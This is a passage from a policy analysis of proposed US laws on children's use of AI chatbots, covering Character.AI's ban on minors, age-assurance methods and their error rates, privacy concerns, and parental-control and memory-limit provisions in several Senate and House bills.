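Character.AI announced its own restriction the day after the senators introduced their bill. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to lawsuits and pressure from regulators. The company had already tried parental controls and stricter content filters, according to *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Conversation, 2026).

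MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) reported that Character.AI would limit minors to two hours a day at first and end their open-ended chats by 25 November. Minors kept access to other features, including creating videos, stories and streams with characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that it immediately raised questions about how the company would identify minors.

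Some minors appear to have stayed on Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the platform's young users, describes the company's enforcement as weak and lying about one's age as easy. Its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal and comes partly from their TikTok posts, so it does not show how many evaded the ban.

Others looked for a replacement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and small developers recruiting users there. Dennis Colley, who launched the companion site HereHaven in January, told the Bureau that he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI alone in three weeks, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where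 he could promote it.

These replacements could be much worse than the product the teenagers had lost. Many required only a ticked box as proof of age, and some offered characters built around self-harm, coercion or incest. Campo could read every conversation on Seewa, although the site told users their chats were encrypted and private. The founder of another platform, OpenCharacter, let users connect models without safety training and said he had found many of their conversations disturbing.

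The Bureau's reporting shows where some users went, but not how many. Seewa had nearly 400 users, compared with Character.AI's 20 million. OpenCharacter had 100,000 and drew its first users from Character.AI communities, but it collected no data on age, so nobody can tell how many were minors whom the ban had excluded. Some teenagers may have stopped using companions, and they would be less likely than those who switched apps to post about it on Reddit.

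Losing access was painful for some users. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one who had relied on a companion app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative play along with it. One stopped using a platform when asked to verify their face. The researchers used a language model to identify posts probably written by teenagers and could not confirm anyone's age. Their study is good evidence that some users felt these losses, but not of how common the losses were or whether the same users were better off a few months later.

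Adults noticed changes too, only some of which were related to protecting children. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* lists age verification, new content restrictions, more advertising and the replacement of popular models.

The GUARD Act could be more effective than Character.AI's ban because it would apply to every provider at once, including small ones, so a teenager who lost one companion could not move to another company that obeyed the law. But the developers the Bureau interviewed worked in France, Canada, Britain and Romania, and American officials would struggle to collect a penalty from a one-person business abroad. Cristina López G, a former analyst who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that some users were already teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

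The bill also does not provide for users who have become attached to a companion. Character.AI gave minors less than four weeks' notice but reduced their hours before the cut-off. Under the bill, companies would have about six months to prepare but would not have to warn children, phase out their access or direct them to other help before freezing their accounts. Congress could add these requirements without weakening the ban.

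## How a service can tell that a user is a minor

A law that treats minors differently works only if companies can tell who the minors are. Their methods range from asking for a birth date to analysing how someone uses an account. All of these methods are called age assurance, and age verification is the strict form that relies on an identity document or a comparable record. Every method sometimes misclassifies a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor, and reducing these errors usually requires collecting more personal data.

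### Birth dates, documents and payment records

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth when someone opens an account. The company stores the date and uses it to choose the adult or teen version of the product. A child can get around this by entering an earlier birth year, and Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* describes such self-declaration as ineffective, though it works for teenagers who answer honestly. OpenAI puts anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 into ChatGPT for Teens, but it never asked Common Sense Media's testers to prove the ages they entered. The GUARD Act would not accept a birth date alone.

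For a document check, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or other identity document and usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. The service then receives the person's date of birth, or only confirmation that they are over 18. The date on a genuine document is almost always right, so most errors come from forged or borrowed documents. A boy who uses his older brother's licence must also pass the face comparison, which is easier if they look alike.

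Built In points out that minors are less likely than adults to have a driving licence or passport. A document check can confirm that someone is an adult, but many 15-year-olds could not use one to prove they are older than 12. This matters for products with different rules for younger children and teenagers.

A company can also check a payment card or a phone account, but this establishes the age of the account holder, who may not be the person using the chatbot. Americans under 18 generally cannot open a credit card account, so a valid card suggests an adult. But parents can add a child to their account, and a child can copy the number from a parent's card. Debit cards are weaker evidence because banks issue them to teenagers. A phone company can confirm the age of the person who pays the bill, but on a family plan that is usually a parent. The chatbot company does not need to keep the card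 or phone number after the check, though the card issuer or phone company may learn which service requested it.

### Estimating age from a face

Face-based estimation needs only a selfie. Software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the person's age as a number, such as 22.4. It does not identify the person, so it does not need a name or a database of faces.

The most thorough public test comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested age-estimation algorithms on millions of official photographs, including pictures from immigration offices and border crossings. They kept adding algorithms, and their results covered 33 by August 2025. On the immigration office photographs, the best algorithms misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by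 a little over two years on average.

An age estimate that is two years too high can make a 17-year-old pass as an adult, so services often set the pass mark well above the legal age. Under a rule called Challenge 25, anyone whose estimated age is 25 or over gets in, and everyone else must prove their age in another way. The share of 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or over ranged from 1.9% with the best algorithm to 52% with the worst.

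The table shows how many people would pass at two pass marks under the newest tested algorithm from Yoti, a British company that sells age checks to online services.

| Actual age | Pass mark of 25 | Pass mark of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| 18 to 71, with each age counted equally | 90.8% | 84.8% |

Raising the estimated age needed to pass a face check from 25 to 28 keeps out most of the 17-year-olds who would otherwise have passed. Most adults still pass without showing ID, but hardly any of the youngest do. Even at 25, more than nine in ten 18-year-olds would have to show a document or prove their age some other way.

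The errors also vary by sex and place of birth. With the same Yoti algorithm and a pass mark of 25, about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia would pass as adults, compared with 2% of boys born there. Among those born in Eastern Europe, 5% of girls and 0.6% of boys would pass. Most of the algorithms were more likely to overestimate girls' ages than boys', so a ban that relied on face checks would protect girls less well.

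Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that the newest age-estimation algorithms had lower average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups. The lowest error rate under Challenge 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

The algorithms may be less accurate at home than in the test. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on carefully taken office photographs, and a teenager's selfie is probably more like the webcam pictures. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates changed when he smiled, frowned or took off his glasses. A minor who narrowly fails could therefore pass by trying again with a different expression, unless the service limits attempts.

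The researchers did not test make-up, disguises or deliberate attacks, such as holding someone else's picture up to the camera. Many services ask for a live selfie to prevent that kind of trick, but a teenager can still ask an older friend to pose for it.

In 2024 Patrick Grother, who leads NIST's biometric testing, told an industry conference that estimating a person's age from their face was potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

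### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

OpenAI combines several of these methods. It asks for a birth date, uses a classifier to look for users who may have lied about it, and offers a selfie or document check to adults wrongly classified as minors.

OpenAI began introducing the classifier in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the main signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. None of these signals proves a user's age on its own. A teacher who asks about algebra every afternoon could be mistaken for a pupil, and a teenager who helps her parents with their tax return for an adult.

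According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically moves an account into the teen version if the classifier estimates that the user is under 18. The user keeps the account but gets stricter limits on subjects such as graphic violence, dieting and romantic role-play. The prediction can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may lose access to it. OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt inviting the user to verify their age.

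Persona, an outside company, handles the appeal. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover the document number. Persona deletes the images within seven days of the check, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen limits and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

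That last step is more convenient for adults, but it also gives teenagers a way to bypass the system. A 15-year-old who uses a parent's verified account will get the adult version no matter how much he writes about school, and so will a 17-year-old who looks 25 and passes the selfie check.

In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. By November, however, the help page offered age verification at any time only to adults whom a new prediction had moved out of the adult version. Other users had to check whether the option was available to them. A fault in the mobile apps caused some people to see an age verification button that they could not use.

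### An illustration of the errors

A classifier like OpenAI's gives each account a score for how likely its user is to be a minor. The company chooses a threshold, and the system flags every account above it. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. Its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and misses 1 million minors. A third of the flagged users are adults, even though the classifier is right about 95% of adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

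Lowering the threshold catches more minors but flags more adults, while raising it does the opposite:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 80% of minors, flags 2% of adults | 8 million | 2 million | 1.8 million | 18% |
| Middle: catches 90%, flags 5% | 9 million | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
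| Low: catches 95%, flags 12% | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 10.8 million | 53% |

As a service lowers its threshold, it flags more adults for each additional minor it catches. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches another million minors and flags 2.7 million more adults, or about three adults for each additional minor. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one flags about 13 adults for each additional minor.

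How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of users who are minors. If half of the users were minors, as might be true of an app built around cartoon characters, the middle threshold would flag 45 million minors and 2.5 million adults. About 95% of the people flagged would then be minors.

The best threshold depends on what happens to the people on each side of it. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version can still use it for work and can usually appeal with a selfie, so a company could reasonably accept many such mistakes to protect more children. Those mistakes would be harder to justify if flagged users lost their accounts.

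Appeals also produce errors. If one in ten of the 9 million flagged minors tried a selfie check, and 5% of those looked old enough to pass, another 45,000 minors would reach the adult version.

### What is known about ChatGPT's errors

OpenAI acknowledges that its predictions are imperfect but has not published the two error rates needed for a calculation like the one above. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation gave a partial figure. OpenAI's system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would have put about 12 million in the adult version.

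These mistakes were more serious because OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which was the subject of the newspaper's report. The company postponed that feature indefinitely in early March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems, and it may have improved the classifier since then. The 12% figure also means little without the share of adults the system wrongly flagged, because OpenAI could catch every minor by flagging everyone.

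TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version as the feature spread around the world. Some of them thought that the appeal process invaded their privacy. The complaints do not show how often the system wrongly flags adults, but even a low rate would affect many people. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so wrongly flagging 1% of adults would put about 9 million people in the teen version.

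The most worrying evidence concerns teenagers who lie about their age. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in August and September 2026, using some accounts registered to adults. None of these accounts switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when the tester wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's January statement that it would choose the safer version when it was unsure of someone's age.

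One possible explanation is that the testers were adults. If they worked office hours on fairly new accounts, their patterns of use may not have resembled a teenager's. Another is that the "stated age" the classifier considers might be only the one given at registration. But a user's plain statement that they are 13 should count for more than the time of day, and a system that doesn't use it will miss some of the easiest cases.

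Users can avoid the classifier altogether by not logging in, because it then has no account history to analyse. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. Common Sense Media's later tests had discouraging results for false ages but did not settle how well OpenAI could detect logged-out teenagers.

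### What other chatbot companies do

When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it said it would combine its own age-prediction model with outside checks, including Persona's. In January 2026 Meta said it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters, along with people who claimed to be adults but whom its software suspected of being minors.

Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use its Claude app. In December 2025 it said that a classifier flags an account for review when the user says in a conversation that they are under 18, and that the company closes the account if the review confirms it. ChatGPT appeared to ignore this kind of statement in the tests. Losing an account by mistake is worse for a user than getting a few unnecessary content limits, so Anthropic has more reason to wait for strong evidence than a service that only limits content.

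Google offers separate versions of Gemini for children under 13 and for teenagers. In 2025 it also began estimating which American account holders were under 18, from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watched. Correctly identifying a child helps only if the version for children is safer. In *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), Common Sense Media announced a "High Risk" rating for both versions and said they appeared to be the adult product with some safety features added.

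### The privacy objection

Privacy groups object that a company cannot identify children without also checking adults. In *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney (2026) called four bills before the Senate Commerce Committee, including KOSA and the CHATBOT Act, "censorious and privacy invasive".

One danger is that thieves will steal the data, which can include a person's face and date of birth and so can't be changed like a password. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals of Discord's decisions about users' ages. ChatGPT's appeals ask for the same kind of document.

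Another concern is anonymity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, sexuality and suicidal thoughts, and some would not ask if they had to show a passport first. Someone who already has an account under their own name and pays by card would lose less anonymity than someone who uses a chatbot without logging in. A law requiring everyone to prove their age would presumably end use without a login.

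Some adults also have no suitable documents. University of Maryland researchers estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million American citizens of voting age had no current driving licence, and that about 2.6 million had no government photo ID of any kind. Face checks would help many of them, but the youngest adults usually fail them even when the software works as intended, so an 18-year-old without a licence could have no way to prove her age.

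Supporters of age checks reply that a service can check someone's age without keeping their identity. Hanaoka and colleagues note that a company can delete a photograph of someone's face once software has estimated their age from it. A document checker can confirm that a user is over 18 without passing on a name. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona partly follows this approach. Persona does not give OpenAI the ID or selfie, but it may keep the images for up to seven days, and it can send OpenAI a full date of birth even though a yes or no would be enough.

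The reply is convincing about the technology but less so about how companies will behave. Users cannot see whether a company has deleted their picture. A trial commissioned by the Australian government concluded in 2025 that age checks could be private and effective. It also found that some providers were preparing to keep more data than they needed in case regulators or the police later asked for it. A law could reduce this risk by banning companies from keeping the data and requiring independent audits.

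The number of people a service checks also affects privacy. In the illustration above, a service that required proof from all its users would collect documents or selfies from as many as 90 million adults. One that used a classifier first would ask at most 4.5 million adults to appeal. But the classifier also reduces privacy, because it analyses everyone's behaviour. Where verification is available, OpenAI lets users opt out of age prediction, but only if they give Persona a selfie or an ID.

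### Age signals from the device

A phone or computer could instead send each app its user's age. The child's age would have to be entered only once, and chatbot companies would not have to collect documents. Apple already lets developers request a user's age range, and parents decide whether a child's account shares it. California passed a law in 2025 that requires operating systems to prompt for every user's age during set-up and pass an age bracket to apps. If someone enters the wrong age, apps may receive the wrong bracket.

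In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose (2026) calls on Congress to require operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag". Parents could turn it on when they set up a device or later in its settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for anyone who had it. They would treat everyone else as an adult, so adult users would not be affected.

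A flag that identifies a user as a child would largely resolve the privacy objection. Adults would not have to prove anything, and a chatbot company would learn only that a user was a child. The flag would also work for children who have no documents and would not depend on how old they look. It would still be sensitive, because a dishonest website could use it to find children.

The greater difficulty is that the flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on. Torney and Radesky argue from experience with social media that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. Parents who do not know their teenager uses chatbots have little reason to look for the setting. A teenager could also use a friend's phone or an old laptop that nobody has flagged.

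Congress could make the flag more effective by requiring devices to offer it to every parent who sets up a child's account, or to turn it on by default for those accounts. It would also need to decide what a chatbot must do when it receives the flag. Ambrose's proposal concerns age-restricted content, which a website can separate from its other pages, but a single ChatGPT conversation can move from algebra to self-harm. Requiring chatbots to switch to a teen version would therefore suit them better than requiring them to block flagged users. The flag would still not distinguish a nine-year-old from a 17-year-old unless the device also sent an age range.

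The flag also could not replace the GUARD Act's age checks for AI companions, because under ITIF's plan a 14-year-old with an unflagged phone would count as an adult. A company could narrow that gap by treating flagged users as minors without further checks and using a classifier to look for minors among the rest based on their behaviour.

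## Parental controls, safety policies and data limits in the other bills

Most of the other federal bills would let minors keep using chatbots under certain conditions. The CHATBOT Act would make a minor's access depend on a parent. The KIDS Act would instead require companies to take a few safety measures and give parents no role in a teenager's chatbot use. The SAFE KIDS Act would add independent audits, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would limit how long a chatbot can use what a child has told it.

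### Family accounts in the CHATBOT Act

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026. Cruz wanted to "put parents back in control", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*. The committee amended the bill in August. The account rules described here come from the April text, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026). The suicide provisions come from the sponsors' descriptions of the amended version.

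Under the bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, which a parent controls. A teenager aged 13 to 17 would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the parent could then decide whether to make it a family account.

These rules apply to services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. They do not apply to customer-service bots or to products limited to education, which the GUARD Act does not expressly exempt. They also might not cover a chatbot inside a social network, because the network's primary function is something else.

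When a teenager tries to open an account, the company must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent". This standard comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. Regulators accept several methods, including a signed form, a card payment and a phone call to trained staff. Most of these show that an adult responded, but not that the adult is the child's parent. The bill does not require companies to ask for identity documents, so an older cousin with a bank card could probably give consent.

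A parent with a family account could limit how long the child uses the chatbot. She could also turn off notifications, purchases, rewards for frequent use and unprompted messages from the chatbot. She could have a label appear at chosen intervals to remind the child that the chatbot is not a person. Another setting would limit how many messages the chatbot could keep in the memory it uses to write replies, or for how long, before the company had to delete them from that memory.

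Every setting would start at its most protective level. How this applies to time limits is unclear, since the most protective limit would allow no use. A company would more likely offer several limits and start with the shortest, and the company would choose how long that limit was.

The parent could also read a full record of the child's conversations and use tools to analyse them "at scale". The tools would help the parents of a teenager like Adam Raine, who allegedly spent hours a day on ChatGPT, because few parents could read that much. The company would have to alert the parent if the child tried to get around a control, such as a time limit, but the April text did not require an alert when a child wrote about suicide.

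The amended version addresses this gap. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify the parents if the minor had a family account. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. That phrase more closely fits the allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam information about how to die than the complaint that Juliana Peralta's chatbot simply kept talking.

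### What happens without a family account or consent

If a teenager's parent consents but does not set up a family account, the April text locks most settings at their most protective level. The parent cannot change them or read the conversations. The memory setting does not lock, so the chatbot could remember the teenager for as long as the company liked. This omission is surprising because the bill treats memory as a safety issue. The bill calls for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study how long a conversation must be before a chatbot stops following its rules.

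A teenager could not open an account without consent. The law would take effect a year after enactment. Companies would then have to close the existing accounts of children without family accounts and teenagers without consent. They would have to delete the personal data in those accounts "immediately", but also provide a copy to any family that asked within 90 days. The bill does not specify how a company could do both, so parents considering a lawsuit would need to request a copy quickly.

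All these duties apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. A company counts as knowing if the circumstances would have made this clear to a reasonable person, but it does not have to check ages. A company would probably meet this standard if a user wrote that they were 13, as Common Sense Media's testers did. But a teenager who entered a false birth year and never mentioned her age might keep her account without consent. The consent rule also applies only when a teenager creates an account, so it appears not to cover teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in.

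Critics expect companies to check ages anyway. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech* describes age verification as a precondition for access under the bill. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) also predicts stricter checks, because companies could be liable for users they should have recognised as minors. The critics are probably right about large companies, which have the most to lose from a mistake.

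Some companies might exclude minors to avoid the cost of complying. EFF points out that many online services responded to COPPA by barring children under 13. Anthropic already bars everyone under 18 from Claude. If other companies did the same, a law meant to let parents decide would leave them with fewer products to choose from.

### The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, which the House passed on 29 June, demands much less. Its chatbot rules come from an earlier bill, the SAFE BOTs Act. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it is an AI system and give them crisis hotline details when they mention suicide, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Companies would also need "reasonable policies" on subjects including sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs and alcohol. The original *SAFE BOTs Act* would stop a chatbot from falsely telling a minor that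 it is a licensed professional.

An earlier version of the package would also have made chatbots advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous use, as Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reported in March.

None of these duties requires parental consent or alerts to parents. The KIDS Act does require parental tools for some online platforms. Under the text prepared for the House vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), a platform is covered only if its users can find and follow one another and its main purpose is sharing material that users have made. That definition fits social media but not ChatGPT. Character.AI might meet it, because its users publish characters for others to talk to, but its lawyers could argue that its main purpose is conversation.

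The bill generally defines a minor as someone under 17, so its chatbot rules would not cover most 17-year-olds' conversations unless those rules set a different age. Amaurie Lacey, whose family is among those suing OpenAI, was 17 when he died.

A company would have these duties if it knew, or should have known, that a user was a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts would likely ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. The CHATBOT Act has a similar test, but a company would have less reason to check everyone's age here, because it could give adults the same notices and hotline details at little cost.

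### One teenager under both bills

Nora, the invented 15-year-old who confided in her homework assistant, would have quite different experiences under the two bills.

Under the CHATBOT Act, Nora enters her real birth date and the company contacts her mother, who makes a small card payment to prove she is an adult and gives consent. Nora does not want anyone reading her chats, so she and her mother agree not to set up a family account. Nora's own account opens with most of its settings locked.

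Nora tells an AI assistant that her family would have an easier time without her. The amended bill requires the assistant to refer her to a crisis service if it detects a risk of suicide. Her mother is not notified, because the duty to notify parents applies only to family accounts. With a family account, her mother would get a notice and could read the conversation. But the assistant would first have to detect the risk, and current chatbots often miss indirect remarks like Nora's.

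The time limit could also cut Nora off. If her allowance ran out at 11.41, the April text would not require the company to keep the conversation open. Congress could fix this by exempting crisis conversations from time limits.

If Nora's mother never answered the company's first message, Nora could not open an account honestly. But she could try again with a false birth year and, if the company did not notice, get the adult version with none of the bill's protections.

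Under the KIDS Act, Nora opens the account herself, and the assistant tells her it is an AI system. When she writes at 11.40, it must offer her a hotline if her message counts as being about suicide. Whether it does is debatable, because she has not mentioned death. The company does not have to tell her mother even if it detects the danger, so Nora keeps the privacy she wanted, but an adult who could help her may never find out.

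### Audits and age checks in the SAFE KIDS Act

Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, co-sponsor the CHATBOT Act. In June they also introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which would require companies to design their chatbots for children's safety, offer parental settings and undergo independent audits.

The SAFE KIDS Act would reverse the CHATBOT Act's approach to age. Companies would have to treat every user as a child until they had verified that the person was 18 or over, according to the *SAFE KIDS Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator John Curtis's office. They would have to use age-estimation technology and, under certain conditions, could rely on an age signal from a phone's operating system or an app store. Teenagers could no longer get the adult version just by entering an earlier birth year, but adults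 whose age the company could not verify would get the children's version.

Deseret News (2026) reported that companies would have to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and keep doing so afterwards. A one-page summary from Senator John Curtis's office lists annual child-safety audits, a system for reporting incidents and a ban on advertising to children, including product placement in conversations. Parents could limit use, restrict features and control permissions for their child's data. They would also receive a notice if someone changed an important safety setting or the child faced "an imminent risk of serious harm".

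The audits address a weakness that parents cannot fix. Nora's mother can shorten her daughter's sessions, but she cannot find out how often the assistant misses a hint about suicide. An auditor could run hundreds of test conversations and compare the results with the previous year's. The value of the audit would depend on who chose the tests. Chatbots that miss indirect statements about suicide would still pass an audit built around explicit ones.

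### Memory limits in the Youth AI Privacy Act

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, limits the personal data that chatbots can use when talking with minors. The rules below are from the substitute he offered in August, to which the Commerce Committee added four amendments. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot may use personal data in a reply only if the data comes from the current session. A session ends 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever comes first. Messages from the chatbot do not extend it.

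A parent could agree to longer sessions of up to 30 days. The company would first have to warn the parent that safeguards may weaken in extended or highly personalised conversations. It could not select the longer period in advance or make it a condition of using the chatbot.

The bill would also ban features that encourage heavy use. Chatbots could not offer minors rewards or badges for time spent, send push notifications or start conversations. They could not show typing bubbles or signs that they were "online", which make a program look like a friend waiting to talk. Companies could not advertise to minors through a chatbot, profile their personalities or train models on their personal data, except to find and reduce risks of harm.

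The limit could help safeguards keep working, but losing earlier context can also be dangerous. If Nora wrote at 11.40 at night and returned at four the next afternoon, more than 12 hours would have passed, so the assistant would have to reply as if the earlier conversation had never happened. If she then asked for help with a story in which the narrator says goodbye to her family, the assistant could not use her earlier messages to recognize that she might be at risk.

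OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to prevent this by carrying warning signs from one chat to the next. Markey's bill could prohibit companies from using them with minors after a session ends. The bill lets companies process a minor's messages to identify and address risks of harm, but it makes no such exception to its limit on what may influence a reply. A company could perhaps use an old warning sign to alert a parent, but not to make the chatbot's next answer safer. Congress could solve the problem by exempting short safety notes from the session limit and barring companies from using them for anything but safety.

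The ban on any "solicitation of engagement" needs similar care. It seems aimed at messages that tempt a child back to the app, but read literally, it could also cover questions clinicians would want a chatbot to ask, such as "Are you safe right now?"

Markey's bill would also fund research that could answer some of the open questions about harm. It authorises $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for a federal programme that studies technology's effects on children, and would extend the programme to chatbots. National health surveys would have to cover how often people use chatbots, why they use them and what effects they perceive.

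### The companion and therapy bills

Two other bills cover narrower subjects. In July 2026, Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill on companion chatbots. It would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots for minors* (2026). Minors could therefore still use some companion chatbots that the GUARD Act would deny them. The SAFE-Teen results suggest that chatbots can follow a specific rule against romance fairly well.

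Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, has a bill on AI used as a therapist. Any such law must specify whether it covers only products sold as therapy or also general-purpose assistants used the same way. A law limited to therapy products would miss most of the teenagers who confide in ChatGPT, but including general-purpose assistants could make them less likely to respond helpfully to users in distress.

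The table compares the four broader bills. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which appears in every row, enforces consumer protection law.

| Bill | Products covered | Age | Main duty | Self-harm provision | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | Services that mainly provide a chatbot | Under 13 and 13–17, with different rules | Family account or parental consent | Reasonable efforts not to assist suicide; crisis referral; notice to parents with a family account | FTC and state attorneys general |
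| KIDS Act (chatbot rules) | Chatbots marketed to consumers | Generally under 17 | Notices and safety policies | Hotline details when a minor raises suicide | FTC and state attorneys general |
| SAFE KIDS Act | AI chatbots | Everyone not verified as 18 or over | Safe design, parental settings and annual audits | Notice of an imminent risk of serious harm | FTC |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbots that simulate interpersonal interaction | Under 18 | Limits on memory, data use and engagement features | None in Markey's text | FTC and state attorneys general |

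### How existing parental controls have worked

OpenAI has offered parental controls in ChatGPT since September 2025. At launch, a parent and a teenager both had to agree to link their accounts. The parent could then set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory and voice mode. Parents could not read the conversations, and learned about their content only if OpenAI sent a safety alert. The teenager could unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI would notify the parent.

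Within days of the launch, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. The CHATBOT Act's alerts might not catch this, because a company may not realise that a new account with a false birth year belongs to a child who already has an account.

Experience with social media suggests that few families will use voluntary controls. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, said about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's. That was about 2% of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States.

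The CHATBOT Act would improve on this by making companies contact a parent before a teenager could open an account. This would at least inform parents who had no idea their child wanted to use a chatbot, but it would not require them to supervise its use. A parent could quickly approve the account, decline the family account and do nothing more. The Government Accountability Office would have to report how many parents adopted family accounts, but it would have three years after enactment to do so.

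Alerts can fail even when families link their accounts, as they did in Common Sense Media's tests. A legal duty to notify parents would give companies a stronger reason to fix such failures. It could also lead companies to send too many alerts, and parents might start ignoring them after repeated false alarms.

### When the parent is absent or hostile

Parental controls depend on a parent who will answer the company's message and use the information well, and some children don't have one. An abusive father could read what his daughter had told a chatbot about him. Parents could learn that their son is gay when he has told no one but the chatbot. Under the CHATBOT Act's April text, a family account gives a parent the full record whether the child is nine or 17, with no exception for abuse. The text also has no rule for when divorced parents disagree.

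The Jed Foundation's survey with Surgo Health suggests that children who confide in chatbots are probably more likely than others to lack supportive parents. A teenager who stops confiding in one because her parents can read her chats may therefore have nobody else to tell. She may also move to an app with weaker safeguards and no parental controls.

EFF adds that the records would attract hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil suits. But EFF goes too far in calling the record permanent, since the April text sets no period for keeping it. The bill also restricts how companies use and keep data collected to comply with the law. However, it does not say when a company must delete old conversations from the parent's record, and many teenagers would reasonably want them deleted before they turned 18.

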